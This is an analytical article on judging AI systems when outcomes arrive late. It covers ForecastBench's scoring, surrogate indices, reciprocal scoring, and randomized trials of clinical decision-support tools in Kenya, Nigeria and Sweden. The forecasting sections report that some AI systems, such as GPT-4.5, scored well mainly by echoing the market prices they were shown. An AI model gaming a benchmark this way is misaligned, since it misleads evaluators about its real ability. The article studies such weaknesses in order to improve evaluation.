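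Outcomes that arrive quickly are also a biased sample of all outcomes. One ForecastBench question asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Like the question about civil war in Sudan, it can resolve early only if the answer is yes. Suppose an evaluator asks 100 questions about whether something will happen within two years, and 15 of the events happen in the first year. The other 85 questions are still open, so a forecaster who answered "100 percent" every time has a perfect Brier score so far. Similarly, Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have been asked many questions about a company's performance in 2025, but a backtest can't use those questions until their answers are known.

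ForecastBench deals with part of this problem by waiting before it ranks a model. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, forecasts begin to resolve after 14 days, but a model joins the main leaderboard only after 50. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reports that it takes about 50 days of predictions to estimate a model's performance reliably. OpenAI's GPT-5, for instance, first took part on August 31, 2025, and was due to join the leaderboard on October 20.

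Some rankings still change after the 50-day wait. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a forum post about the benchmark, cites the organizers' finding that about 70 percent of the top quarter keep their place after 50 days. The wait is also too short for long-range questions. The benchmark asks for forecasts of economic and other data over eight periods, from 7 days to 10 years, and only the 7-day and 30-day forecasts can resolve within 50 days.

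Early results can be misleading even when all the questions are of one kind. ForecastBench has a preliminary leaderboard that ranks new models on data questions alone. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models scored above the median of the *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. By April, after more questions had resolved, three of the four had dropped below it, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Good Judgment, which has an interest in the comparison because it sells human forecasts, attributes the drop to noise in a small sample.

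The original version of ForecastBench also gave temporary scores to forecasts on questions from prediction markets and similar sites. Until a question resolved, the benchmark compared each forecast with the previous day's crowd forecast. Karger and colleagues justify this on the grounds that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date gets closer. When that date is still years away, however, the score mainly measures agreement with the crowd.

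### Surrogate endpoints

To avoid waiting for late outcomes, medical researchers have long used *surrogate endpoints*, which are early measurements they believe predict those outcomes. Cancer trials, for example, may measure whether tumors shrink instead of how long patients live.

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2019) combines several early measurements into one prediction of the late outcome. Suppose a school district has randomly assigned some children to smaller classes and wants to know the effect on high school graduation. The children won't graduate for years, but the district has their math and reading scores. It also has older records of scores and graduation for other children.

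The researchers first use the older records to predict graduation from test scores. They might find that the graduation rate is 0.5 percentage points higher for each extra point in math and 1 percentage point higher for each extra point in reading. They then apply these figures to the experiment. If smaller classes raised math scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1, or 4 percentage points.

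The main condition is that the early measurements carry the whole effect on the late outcome. Let $W$ be whether a child was in a smaller class, $S$ the test scores, $X$ the child's characteristics at the start, and $Y$ graduation. The condition is

$$Y \perp W \mid S, X$$

Using test scores to estimate how smaller classes affect graduation assumes that, among children with the same characteristics and test scores, those from smaller classes are no more or less likely to graduate than the others. If smaller classes also improve children's behavior or persistence in ways that tests don't measure, the assumption fails and the estimate leaves out part of the benefit.

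A surrogate can also make something useless look effective. If people who click on an ordinary ad often buy the product, a company might use clicks to predict sales. A clickbait ad would get many clicks from people with no interest in the product, so the predicted sales would not happen. Athey and colleagues suggest adding a second measurement, such as time spent on the website, which would reduce the error but might not remove it.

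A second condition, *comparability*, is that the relationship between early measurements and the late outcome is the same in the older records as in the experiment. This condition can fail if the population changes.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a California job training program from the late 1980s. In Riverside County, researchers had randomly assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to the program and 1,040 to a control group. Over the next nine years, the program raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term Riverside results and tried to predict them from early employment, earnings and welfare records. They used data on 13,725 people in three other counties to learn how early and late results were linked.

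| Quarters of early data | Estimate if the early effect lasts | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

After six quarters, the surrogate index was close to the true effect. Assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate almost twice the true effect, because the program's benefits faded.

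With only one quarter of data, the surrogate index greatly underestimated the program's effect. Among people with similar characteristics and first-quarter records, those in the program went on to have an average employment rate 5.2 percentage points higher than those outside it, so the first-quarter records reflected only a small part of the effect. With six quarters of data, this difference fell to 0.4 percentage points.

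The comparability condition did not hold even with six quarters of data, because people in Riverside worked slightly less over the nine years than similar people in the other counties. This probably had little effect on the result, since a gap that affects the program and control groups equally cancels out when the researchers subtract one group's outcome from the other's.

The main weakness is that an evaluator can't check the first condition before the late outcomes arrive. Athey and colleagues could check it only because nine years had passed. Without that condition, six quarters of data would have been consistent with any effect from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise. Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a library of early measurements that have worked for particular kinds of programs, but one success with job training is weak evidence that the approach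 would work in medicine.

An evaluator could use the same method in a trial of an AI system, using old records to link early results to later ones. It would work only if the AI affected the late outcome entirely through what the early measurements capture. In cancer screening, the number of cancers found would be a poor surrogate for deaths prevented, because some of those cancers would never have caused harm. A surrogate index also estimates only an average effect, so it can't show which of the AI's decisions were right.

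### Predicting what other forecasters will say

Some questions have no useful early measurement, such as how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes putting such questions to two separate groups of skilled forecasters and rewarding each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends the method for questions about threats to humanity's survival, where feedback is slow.

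Let $m$ be the other group's median and $f$ a forecaster's answer. If the penalty is the squared distance between them, the expected penalty is

$$E[(f-m)^2] = (f - E[m])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(m)$$

The forecaster's best answer is therefore their best guess of the other group's median. If they expect that group to be accurate, with no consistent bias, this is also their best guess of the truth.

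The incentive weakens if a forecaster knows something that the other team doesn't. Suppose a forecaster has read an untranslated article with evidence that a pandemic is more likely. Using this evidence would only move the forecast away from the other team's. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.5 percent. But a person who finds it must also persuade teammates before the team's median moves.

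Forecasters could also agree on an answer that takes no effort, since everyone scores well if everyone says zero. Karger and colleagues address this by including forecasters known to work hard, so that the others have to work hard to match them.

An evaluator who scores an AI this way measures expert agreement again. If the AI correctly puts the chance of an event at 60 percent but predicts that the experts will say 30, it will score better by answering 30. Past outcomes still matter indirectly, because the evaluator can choose experts with good records. But those records may come from questions that resolved within months, and they don't prove that the experts can forecast a century ahead.

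Karger and colleagues tested the method in June 2021 on questions whose answers would be known within weeks, covering COVID-19, the weather, the stock market and oil prices. They randomly divided 1,284 people recruited online into three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for coming close to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and the third had no incentive to be accurate. The table gives each group's median error (lower is better), adjusted so that the average error in the group with no incentive is 0.

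| Group | Error in the middle forecast | Error across five forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive to be accurate | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, in the first column, the two prize groups were almost identical, and both did significantly better than the group with no incentive. On the second measure, people rewarded for accuracy did significantly better than those rewarded for matching superforecasters, but this measure is flawed because it penalizes people for honestly giving a wide range. Participants gave five values for each question, from one they thought the result had a 5 percent chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95 percent chance of falling below. The measure adds up the squared distances of all five values from the result.

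In the experiment, reciprocal scoring motivated people about as well as a prize for accuracy. But the questions were short-term, and the superforecasters had a known record on similar ones, so the experiment cannot show that the method works on questions about the distant future.

In a second study, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19 under 13 possible policies or combinations of policies. The teams' rankings of the options by how many lives they would save in 2020 had a correlation of 0.83. This agreement is less impressive because the forecasters were paid to agree, although the teams could not communicate. In an anonymous survey afterward, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

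We cannot observe how many people would have died under policies the government never adopted. But the forecasters also predicted deaths without any new policy. Their combined median for 2020 was 280,000, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died by the end of that September. Their ranking of the policies could still be right, since it depends on differences between forecasts. They rated a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues note that the order in their question was stricter than most that US officials imposed.

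## Trials that measured both

A hospital considering an AI system can give it to some doctors, chosen at random, and have the others work as before. It then records what happens to every patient in both groups, so it can compare the two policies without guessing what would have happened under one it never adopted.

Let $Y_i(1)$ be patient $i$'s outcome if the doctor has the AI, and $Y_i(0)$ the outcome if not. Because chance decides which of the two the hospital sees, the groups are alike on average, and the difference between them estimates the AI's average effect:

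$$E[Y \mid \text{AI}] - E[Y \mid \text{no AI}] = E[Y(1) - Y(0)]$$

In the radiotherapy example, a trial would show about 80 deaths per 200 patients without the survival model and 100 with it, so the hospital would reject the model even if its AUROC was high.

A trial of a bail tool would deal with hidden outcomes in a similar way. The researchers would count missed court dates among all defendants in each group, including those in jail, who can't miss any, so they would never need to know what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They would also have to compare how many defendants were jailed in each group, because otherwise a tool that recommended jailing everyone would get the best result.

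Randomization makes the groups comparable, but their records can still be incomplete. If an AI prompts doctors to order more tests, those doctors will find more disease in the AI group even if both groups are equally sick. Like a surrogate index, a trial gives only an average effect.

### The AI and its users

A trial of this kind measures the AI together with the people who use it, and the combination can be much worse than the AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases, some with access to GPT-4. Experts who didn't know which doctors had the AI gave a median score of 76 percent to those with it and 74 percent to those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

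The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions. Either way, an evaluator who scored only the model would have expected a large benefit.

### Physicians' ratings in Kenya

The fullest comparison of expert ratings with patients' outcomes comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who train for three years in clinical medicine and are not physicians. Penda's AI Consult tool sends the clinician's notes to GPT-4o in the background and displays a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

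Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave the tool to half of the clinicians at each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians, who knew nothing about the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits. In the main study period, they found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the AI group. About 49 percent of visits in the AI group had a treatment error, compared with about 57 percent in the other group (calculated from the published reductions).

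The effect depended on what Penda did to get clinicians to use the tool. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4 percent lower in the AI group, a difference that could easily be chance. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of AI-group visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40 percent to 20 percent. Penda had also made the tool faster and adjusted its prompts during the first month, so coaching may not explain the whole drop.

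The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error, with kappas of 0.22 to 0.29. Random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create a false one. A shared preference for fuller notes would be a bigger problem because it could favor the AI group, whose median note was about 600 characters long by the end of the study, compared with 490 in the other group.

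Two OpenAI models also rated the records, and their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors (19 and 22 percent) than the physicians' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because AI Consult had already checked the same notes. Clinicians in the AI group had in effect revised their work to meet one language model's criteria before another rated it. OpenAI, which makes the model inside AI Consult, funded the study and selected the physician raters.

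Eight days after each visit, Penda phoned patients to ask how they were. In the AI group 3.8 percent were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and fewer than 40 percent of patients answered.

Another outcome, whether patients sought care outside Penda, would have been misleading even with perfect follow-up. Counting those visits as failures would have rewarded bad prescribing. Of the patients who received drugs the raters judged inappropriate, 7.9 percent sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3 percent of those who received only appropriate drugs. Patients may have been more content when they got the drugs they wanted.

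### The 2026 trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran a larger test of patients' outcomes at 16 Penda clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency or higher-level care, and suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Experts also rated the records of 2,000 visits.

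The table gives adjusted odds ratios, meaning the odds with the AI divided by the odds without it. A ratio above 1 is better in the first three rows, and a ratio below 1 is better in the last two.

| Measure | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rate the diagnosis appropriate | 1.74 | 1.28 to 2.36 |
| Experts rate the treatment plan appropriate | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Experts rate the notes comprehensive | 1.68 | 1.24 to 2.27 |
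| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| Death or hospitalization | 0.77 | 0.30 to 1.94 |

The experts clearly preferred the records of clinicians who had the AI. The estimates for patients' outcomes also favor the AI, but both intervals include 1, so the trial did not show that patients did better.

Treatment failure was partly a matter of expert opinion. Research assistants phoned the patients, and two family physicians then decided independently whether each reported event counted as a failure and was related to the original illness. If they disagreed, a third decided. The physicians did not know which clinicians had the AI, which protects against favoritism. But they came from the same panel of six that rated the records, so the trial compares experts' opinions of a visit with their opinions of what happened afterward.

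### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0 percent). The unadjusted odds ratio of 1.08 is slightly against the AI, while the adjusted odds ratio of 0.77 favors it.

The likely reason is that the researchers randomized clinicians, not patients, and the two groups of clinicians worked in different places. At the Zimmerman clinic, the AI group saw 1,088 patients and the control group 401. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If failures are more common at the clinics where the AI group saw most of its patients, the raw comparison will count that against the AI. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

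| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Failures at clinic A | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Failures at clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Total | 98 of 4,000 (2.5%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) |

The AI reduces failures at both clinics but looks harmful when their results are combined, because three-quarters of its patients went to the clinic with more failures.

The adjusted odds ratio is the better guide because it accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. It is still fragile, since the trial had only 196 failures, about two per clinician. The researchers also lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the control group. Although this difference of 32 patients is tiny compared with 4,700, it is not small compared with 100 failures.

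### Too few failures to count

The most obvious explanation for better ratings without a proven benefit to patients is that the trial was too small. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from $p_1$ to $p_2$, at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

patients. For a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent, this is

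$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0196 + 0.0148)}{0.005^2} \approx 10{,}800$$

Patients who see the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional patient of that clinician adds less information than a patient of a different clinician would. Agweyu and colleagues allowed for this by multiplying their sample size by 1.5. With the same adjustment, detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.5 percent would require about 16,200 patients per group. They had about 4,700, because they had planned to detect a much larger fall, from 2 to 1 percent. This gave them only about a one in three chance of detecting the smaller fall.

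The trial's estimate of the AI's effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. This range makes a large benefit or a large harm unlikely, but it provides little evidence about whether the AI has a modest benefit.

Failures were rare because most patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The first Penda study also fits this explanation, since raters found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the AI, but only about 4 percent of the patients who answered the phone were not feeling better.

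If the AI prevents a treatment error in 7 of every 100 visits, and each error raises the patient's risk of treatment failure by two percentage points, the AI would prevent 1.4 failures per 1,000 visits. By the formula above, a trial would need about 150,000 patients per group to detect this effect, even before allowing for clustering. Deaths and hospitalizations are rarer than treatment failures. Only 31 patients in the trial died or went to the hospital, and simulations suggested that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients.

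### Ignored advice and late benefits

Clinicians also often did not follow the advice fully. When experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial, they rated about 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these cases, partly in 57.3 percent and not at all in 23.2 percent. The experts thought the clinician's choice was justified only 28.4 percent of the time.

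Better use of the advice might have had a larger effect on patients. But the ratings of diagnoses and treatment plans improved even with this level of use, so ignored advice can't explain why patient outcomes didn't match the ratings.

The 14-day follow-up may also have been too short. Treating high blood pressure prevents strokes years later, which a two-week follow-up can't show. But if this were the main explanation, the records should show that clinicians with the AI found or treated more long-term illness, and they don't. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7 percent of adults in the AI group and 5.5 percent in the control group. They started treatment for 17 percent of those patients in the AI group and 24 percent in the control group. These differences weren't statistically significant, and they don't suggest a benefit that would appear later.

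These figures are also some evidence that the AI improved the notes more than the care. The AI made no significant difference to correct antibiotic use in feverish patients, to malaria prescriptions, or to the diagnosis of malnutrition in children. Some of these comparisons involved only a few dozen patients, so they can't rule out an improvement. The three expert ratings rose by almost the same amount, which could be because fuller notes made everything else in the record look better, or because the AI improved all three equally.

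### Physicians who had met the patient

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of 660 patients at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Health workers examined each patient and wrote a care plan, which they could revise after receiving feedback from a language model. A physician independently examined and treated the same patients, then judged both versions of each plan without being told which was which. Since nobody carried out the health workers' plans, the AI could not affect the patients' health.

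The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54 percent of patients and reported that the AI helped them provide better care in 95 percent of cases. The physicians who had treated the patients found something wrong with 64 percent of the original plans, and the AI reduced this share by only 0.9 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

For 59 patients, academic physicians also judged the plans, using only the written records and test results:

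| Who judged the 59 pairs of plans | Original plans with an error | Change with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Academic physicians reading the records | 63% | −15.8 points |
| Physicians who had treated the patients | 93% | −3.6 points (not significant) |

The researchers picked these patients because the treating physician had considered the original plan especially harmful or had rated the two versions very differently, so the size of the gap may not be typical. But both rows concern the same patients and plans, so the choice of expert made a large difference.

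Laboratory tests showed little benefit from the AI. The researchers offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms. With the AI, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary tests for malaria but more for the other two. They were no better at testing the patients who had any of the three conditions.

This is good evidence that judging an AI by reading records can exaggerate its benefit, but the treating physicians were also an imperfect standard. They compared each plan with their own, so they may have marked down good advice they hadn't thought of. They also failed to order tests for most of the patients who turned out to have a urinary infection or anemia.

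Much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the academic physicians expected more benefit from the AI's suggested extra treatment than the treating physicians did. Abaluck and colleagues suggest that the academic physicians may have understood the long-term risks better, or that the treating physicians may have known from meeting the patients that more aggressive treatment was unlikely to succeed. Only long-term outcomes could show which group was right.

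### Interval cancers in Sweden

Interval cancers are a natural outcome to count in mammography trials. The largest such trial, MASAI, randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan, and it marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results after two years of follow-up. The counts below appear in ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* and Healthcare in Europe's *Trial results surpass expectations*.

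| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 338/420 = 80.5% | 262/355 = 73.8% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. MASAI was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether a new method is at most slightly worse than the old one. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20 percent higher than the standard rate. The top of the interval, 1.18, is just below that limit of 1.20, so the AI passed.

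The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not prove that the AI reduced interval cancers. But Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) quotes a radiologist who treats the 12 percent reduction as an established benefit. Proving a difference of this size would take about 590,000 women per group, by the same formula as before. The result is still useful because the AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent, and a health service may value equally good screening that takes less work.

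The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant but is hard to interpret. Radiologists found 76 more cancers with the AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. The remaining difference of 65 must include cancers that standard screening would have found at a later round, cancers that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis), and chance variation between the groups.

To see how much overdiagnosis could matter, suppose that all 76 additional cancers were harmless and that the AI prevented no interval cancers at all. Sensitivity would then be

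$$\frac{262 + 76}{262 + 76 + 93} = 78.4\%$$

compared with 73.8 percent for standard screening. Measured sensitivity would rise by 4.6 points without helping a single woman. The actual rise was 6.7 points.

This extreme case is unlikely. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, meaning they had spread into surrounding tissue. An expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This is some evidence of benefit, though such a cancer could also grow too slowly to matter.

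The next screening round would be a better test. If the AI found dangerous cancers earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find in that round. Finding overdiagnosed cancers would not cause this drop if later scans would never have detected them. The most important outcome is death from breast cancer, and Sánchez points out that none of MASAI's three published analyses measured deaths or overdiagnosis.

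### Trials in which outcomes improved

Most trials of AI-assisted decisions measure an earlier result instead of the delayed outcome. In one colonoscopy trial that Sánchez describes, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. The researchers did not measure how many patients later developed cancer. In a stroke trial, software that detected blocked arteries and alerted the medical team shortened the time to treatment by about 11 minutes, but the researchers did not design the trial to show whether patients recovered better.

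A trial in child protection did find better outcomes. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied social workers in a US county who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the workers could see an AI score from 1 to 20 predicting how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 percent lower among children in these families, although the overall rate of investigation stayed the same.

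Hospital records suit this purpose well, because they cover children whether or not anyone investigated their families, and the child protection agency doesn't produce them. They are still a proxy for abuse and neglect, since many injuries are accidents and much neglect never leads to a hospital visit.

The workers did not simply follow the score, and children with high scores were no more likely to be investigated than before. An evaluator who measured only how closely the workers' decisions matched the tool's predictions would have concluded that the tool was useless. The workers' notes suggest that it drew their attention to other information, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. This explanation is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the researchers did not randomize what the workers paid attention to.

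*Integrating artificial intelligence into venous thromboembolism care* describes a hospital trial of 19,785 patients. An AI system recalculated each patient's risk of a blood clot every six hours and texted doctors when the risk was high. Clots fell by 46 percent, but the share of patients who received appropriate preventive treatment, a standard measure of good care, did not rise.

Doctors used 24 percent more mechanical prevention and more intensive drug treatment, so the AI may have worked by changing the kind of prevention rather than how many patients got it. The absolute reduction was about 23 clots per 10,000 patients. Because the result depended on a few dozen events, the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger. An evaluator who looked only at whether treatment was appropriate would have missed this benefit, whereas one who looked only at expert ratings in Kenya would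 have been more optimistic than the patients' outcomes justified.

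## Forecasters who copy the crowd

The trials measured expert opinion and outcomes separately, so the two could differ. They are harder to separate in forecasting because other people's forecasts are often public. An AI that repeats accurate forecasts will get a good outcome score just by agreeing with experts.

Suppose a prediction market, where people bet on future events, puts the chance of an event at 80 percent, but the true chance is 85 percent. One forecaster copies the price, and another works out the true chance. Their expected Brier scores are

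$$\text{Copier: } (0.80-0.85)^2 + 0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.1300 \qquad \text{Better forecaster: } 0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.1275$$

The difference is the squared error in the price, 0.0025. A forecaster who knew nothing and said 50 percent would score 0.25, so copying the price gives 98 percent of the improvement possible from knowing the true chance. An evaluator would need about 1,600 independent questions like this one to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the better forecaster's advantage.

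### How ForecastBench scores forecasts

ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for half of its questions. Bastani and colleagues explain that each round has 500 questions. Software uses public records to generate 250 *dataset questions*, such as whether Summer McIntosh will still hold a certain swimming world record in a month. The other 250 are *market questions* from prediction markets and forecasting sites. One asked whether US authorities would report at least 10,000 cases of bird flu before 2026. The two halves count equally toward the overall score.

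AI systems join at different times and answer different questions, so the benchmark adjusts their scores for question difficulty. It measures the difficulty of a market question by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the price was 70 percent and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.09. A forecaster who said 80 percent has a Brier score of 0.04, and subtracting the difficulty gives an adjusted score of −0.05. An adjusted score of zero means the forecaster was as accurate as the market. Dataset questions have no price, so a statistical model estimates their difficulty from how well forecasters did on them.

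The leaderboard then adds back the average difficulty of all the questions and converts the result to a *Brier Index*:

$$\text{Brier Index} = \left(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier}}\right) \times 100$$

On the index, perfect foresight scores 100 and always forecasting 50 percent scores 50. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, by Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, described the index as strictly proper, meaning that only an honest forecast maximizes the expected score. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, acknowledged that this was wrong after a reader objected. On a single question about an event with an 80 percent chance, an honest forecast has an expected score of 68, while a forecast of 100 percent has an expected score of 80. This incentive to exaggerate nearly disappears over hundreds of questions, and the index always ranks forecasters in the same order as their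 average Brier scores.

The human baseline consists of 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. They could see the market prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36 percent seemed about right.

Copying the market price works well, even though the price shown is typically ten days old by the time forecasts are due. In 2025, Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, scored better on market questions than any other AI, including newer models. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median difference from the price was half a percentage point. The researchers concluded that its score was a poor measure of its forecasting ability.

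### The claim of parity

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, made by Cassi AI, searches for recent information, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to combine their reasoning into a final answer. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

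The evidence for parity is mostly that tests failed to find a difference. The test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, and the tests for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind gave 0.14 to 0.16. These results are compatible with equal skill, but also with a real gap in either direction that the data are too limited to detect. The institute says that the results fit parity better than they fit an AI lead, and that its comparison becomes less reliable as the 2024 forecasts get older.

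Today's systems have not answered the superforecasters' questions, so on market questions the two are each compared with the market instead. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0173 better than the market's on their questions, and Cassi's was 0.0220 better on later ones. These margins are comparable only if the market has remained equally hard to beat.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied a week later that the AI systems were competing against people who had stopped forecasting two years earlier. Good Judgment has a commercial stake in the result, but some of its objections are sound. The superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although research has found that teams do better. In an earlier post, Good Judgment said that about eight people had answered each question, compared with at least 16 in even its most basic paid work. ForecastBench therefore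 compares AI systems with human forecasts that may not be the best superforecasters can produce.

Good Judgment also objected that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were copying prices. It cited a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions in which an AI did about as well as the market, but no better. The AI's explanation of one forecast included the words "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment added that superforecasters beat the market on such decisions, for example by giving a September 2025 rate cut a 100 percent chance when market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. That example is weak evidence, because a reckless forecaster who said 100 percent would have earned the same perfect score.

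The institute promised a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. No results from it appear to be public as of early December.

### The score for submitting the price

A forum post in August 2026 by the pseudonymous Dominus addressed the copying objection by calculating what a forecaster would score by submitting the market price unchanged. The table compares that score with others on market questions:

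| Forecaster | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copier of the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copier of the price on the due date | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

The first two rows are medians from 30 pairs of runs on identical questions. The models scored much better when they saw the price, but they would have scored better still by repeating it. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than they would have by copying the price shown.

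The method matches the institute's own documents. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the difficulty of market questions comes from the market's Brier score and that the price shown is about ten days old. Putting the average difficulty, 0.0769, into the published formula for the Brier Index gives 72.3, the score for copying the due-date price. For the shown price, Dominus added 0.0076 to the average difficulty because the older price was that much less accurate on the 3,175 questions where both prices were known.

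Dominus also tested each of 527 entries, redrawing its questions at random 2,000 times to see how much its average score depended on luck. After correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price, and none was significantly better. The post describes this as the price the forecasters were shown, but the test used the price on the due date, which nobody had seen when the questions were set. That made the comparison harder on the forecasters, and some of the 442 entries may have matched or beaten the older price.

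Without the correction, only Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) beat the due-date price. About 90 entries were close enough to the market that their true advantage could be zero, and about two of those would be expected to appear to beat it by luck alone. Dominus argues that the uncorrected results are still meaningful for Cassi's system and the superforecasters, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who earned the title in earlier tournaments, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out for ranking first on largely the same data.

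Cassi's system scored above both copiers, so simply copying either price doesn't explain its result. It may still have started from the price and adjusted it, as some of the superforecasters did. The superforecasters' result is based on only 57 resolved market questions, too few to determine whether they or Cassi's system is better.

Published scores from different dates are not comparable either. The superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and their advantage over the market were unchanged. The average difficulty of the whole pool had risen, and the leaderboard adds that average to everyone's score. Dominus recommends publishing the adjusted score and adding a line to the leaderboard that shows the score a copier would get.

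### Metaculus's professionals and bots

Metaculus avoids two of these problems by recruiting professional forecasters for each season and hiding their forecasts from the bots. The professionals can read and discuss one another's forecasts. Bots can still search for prices on other sites and copy them.

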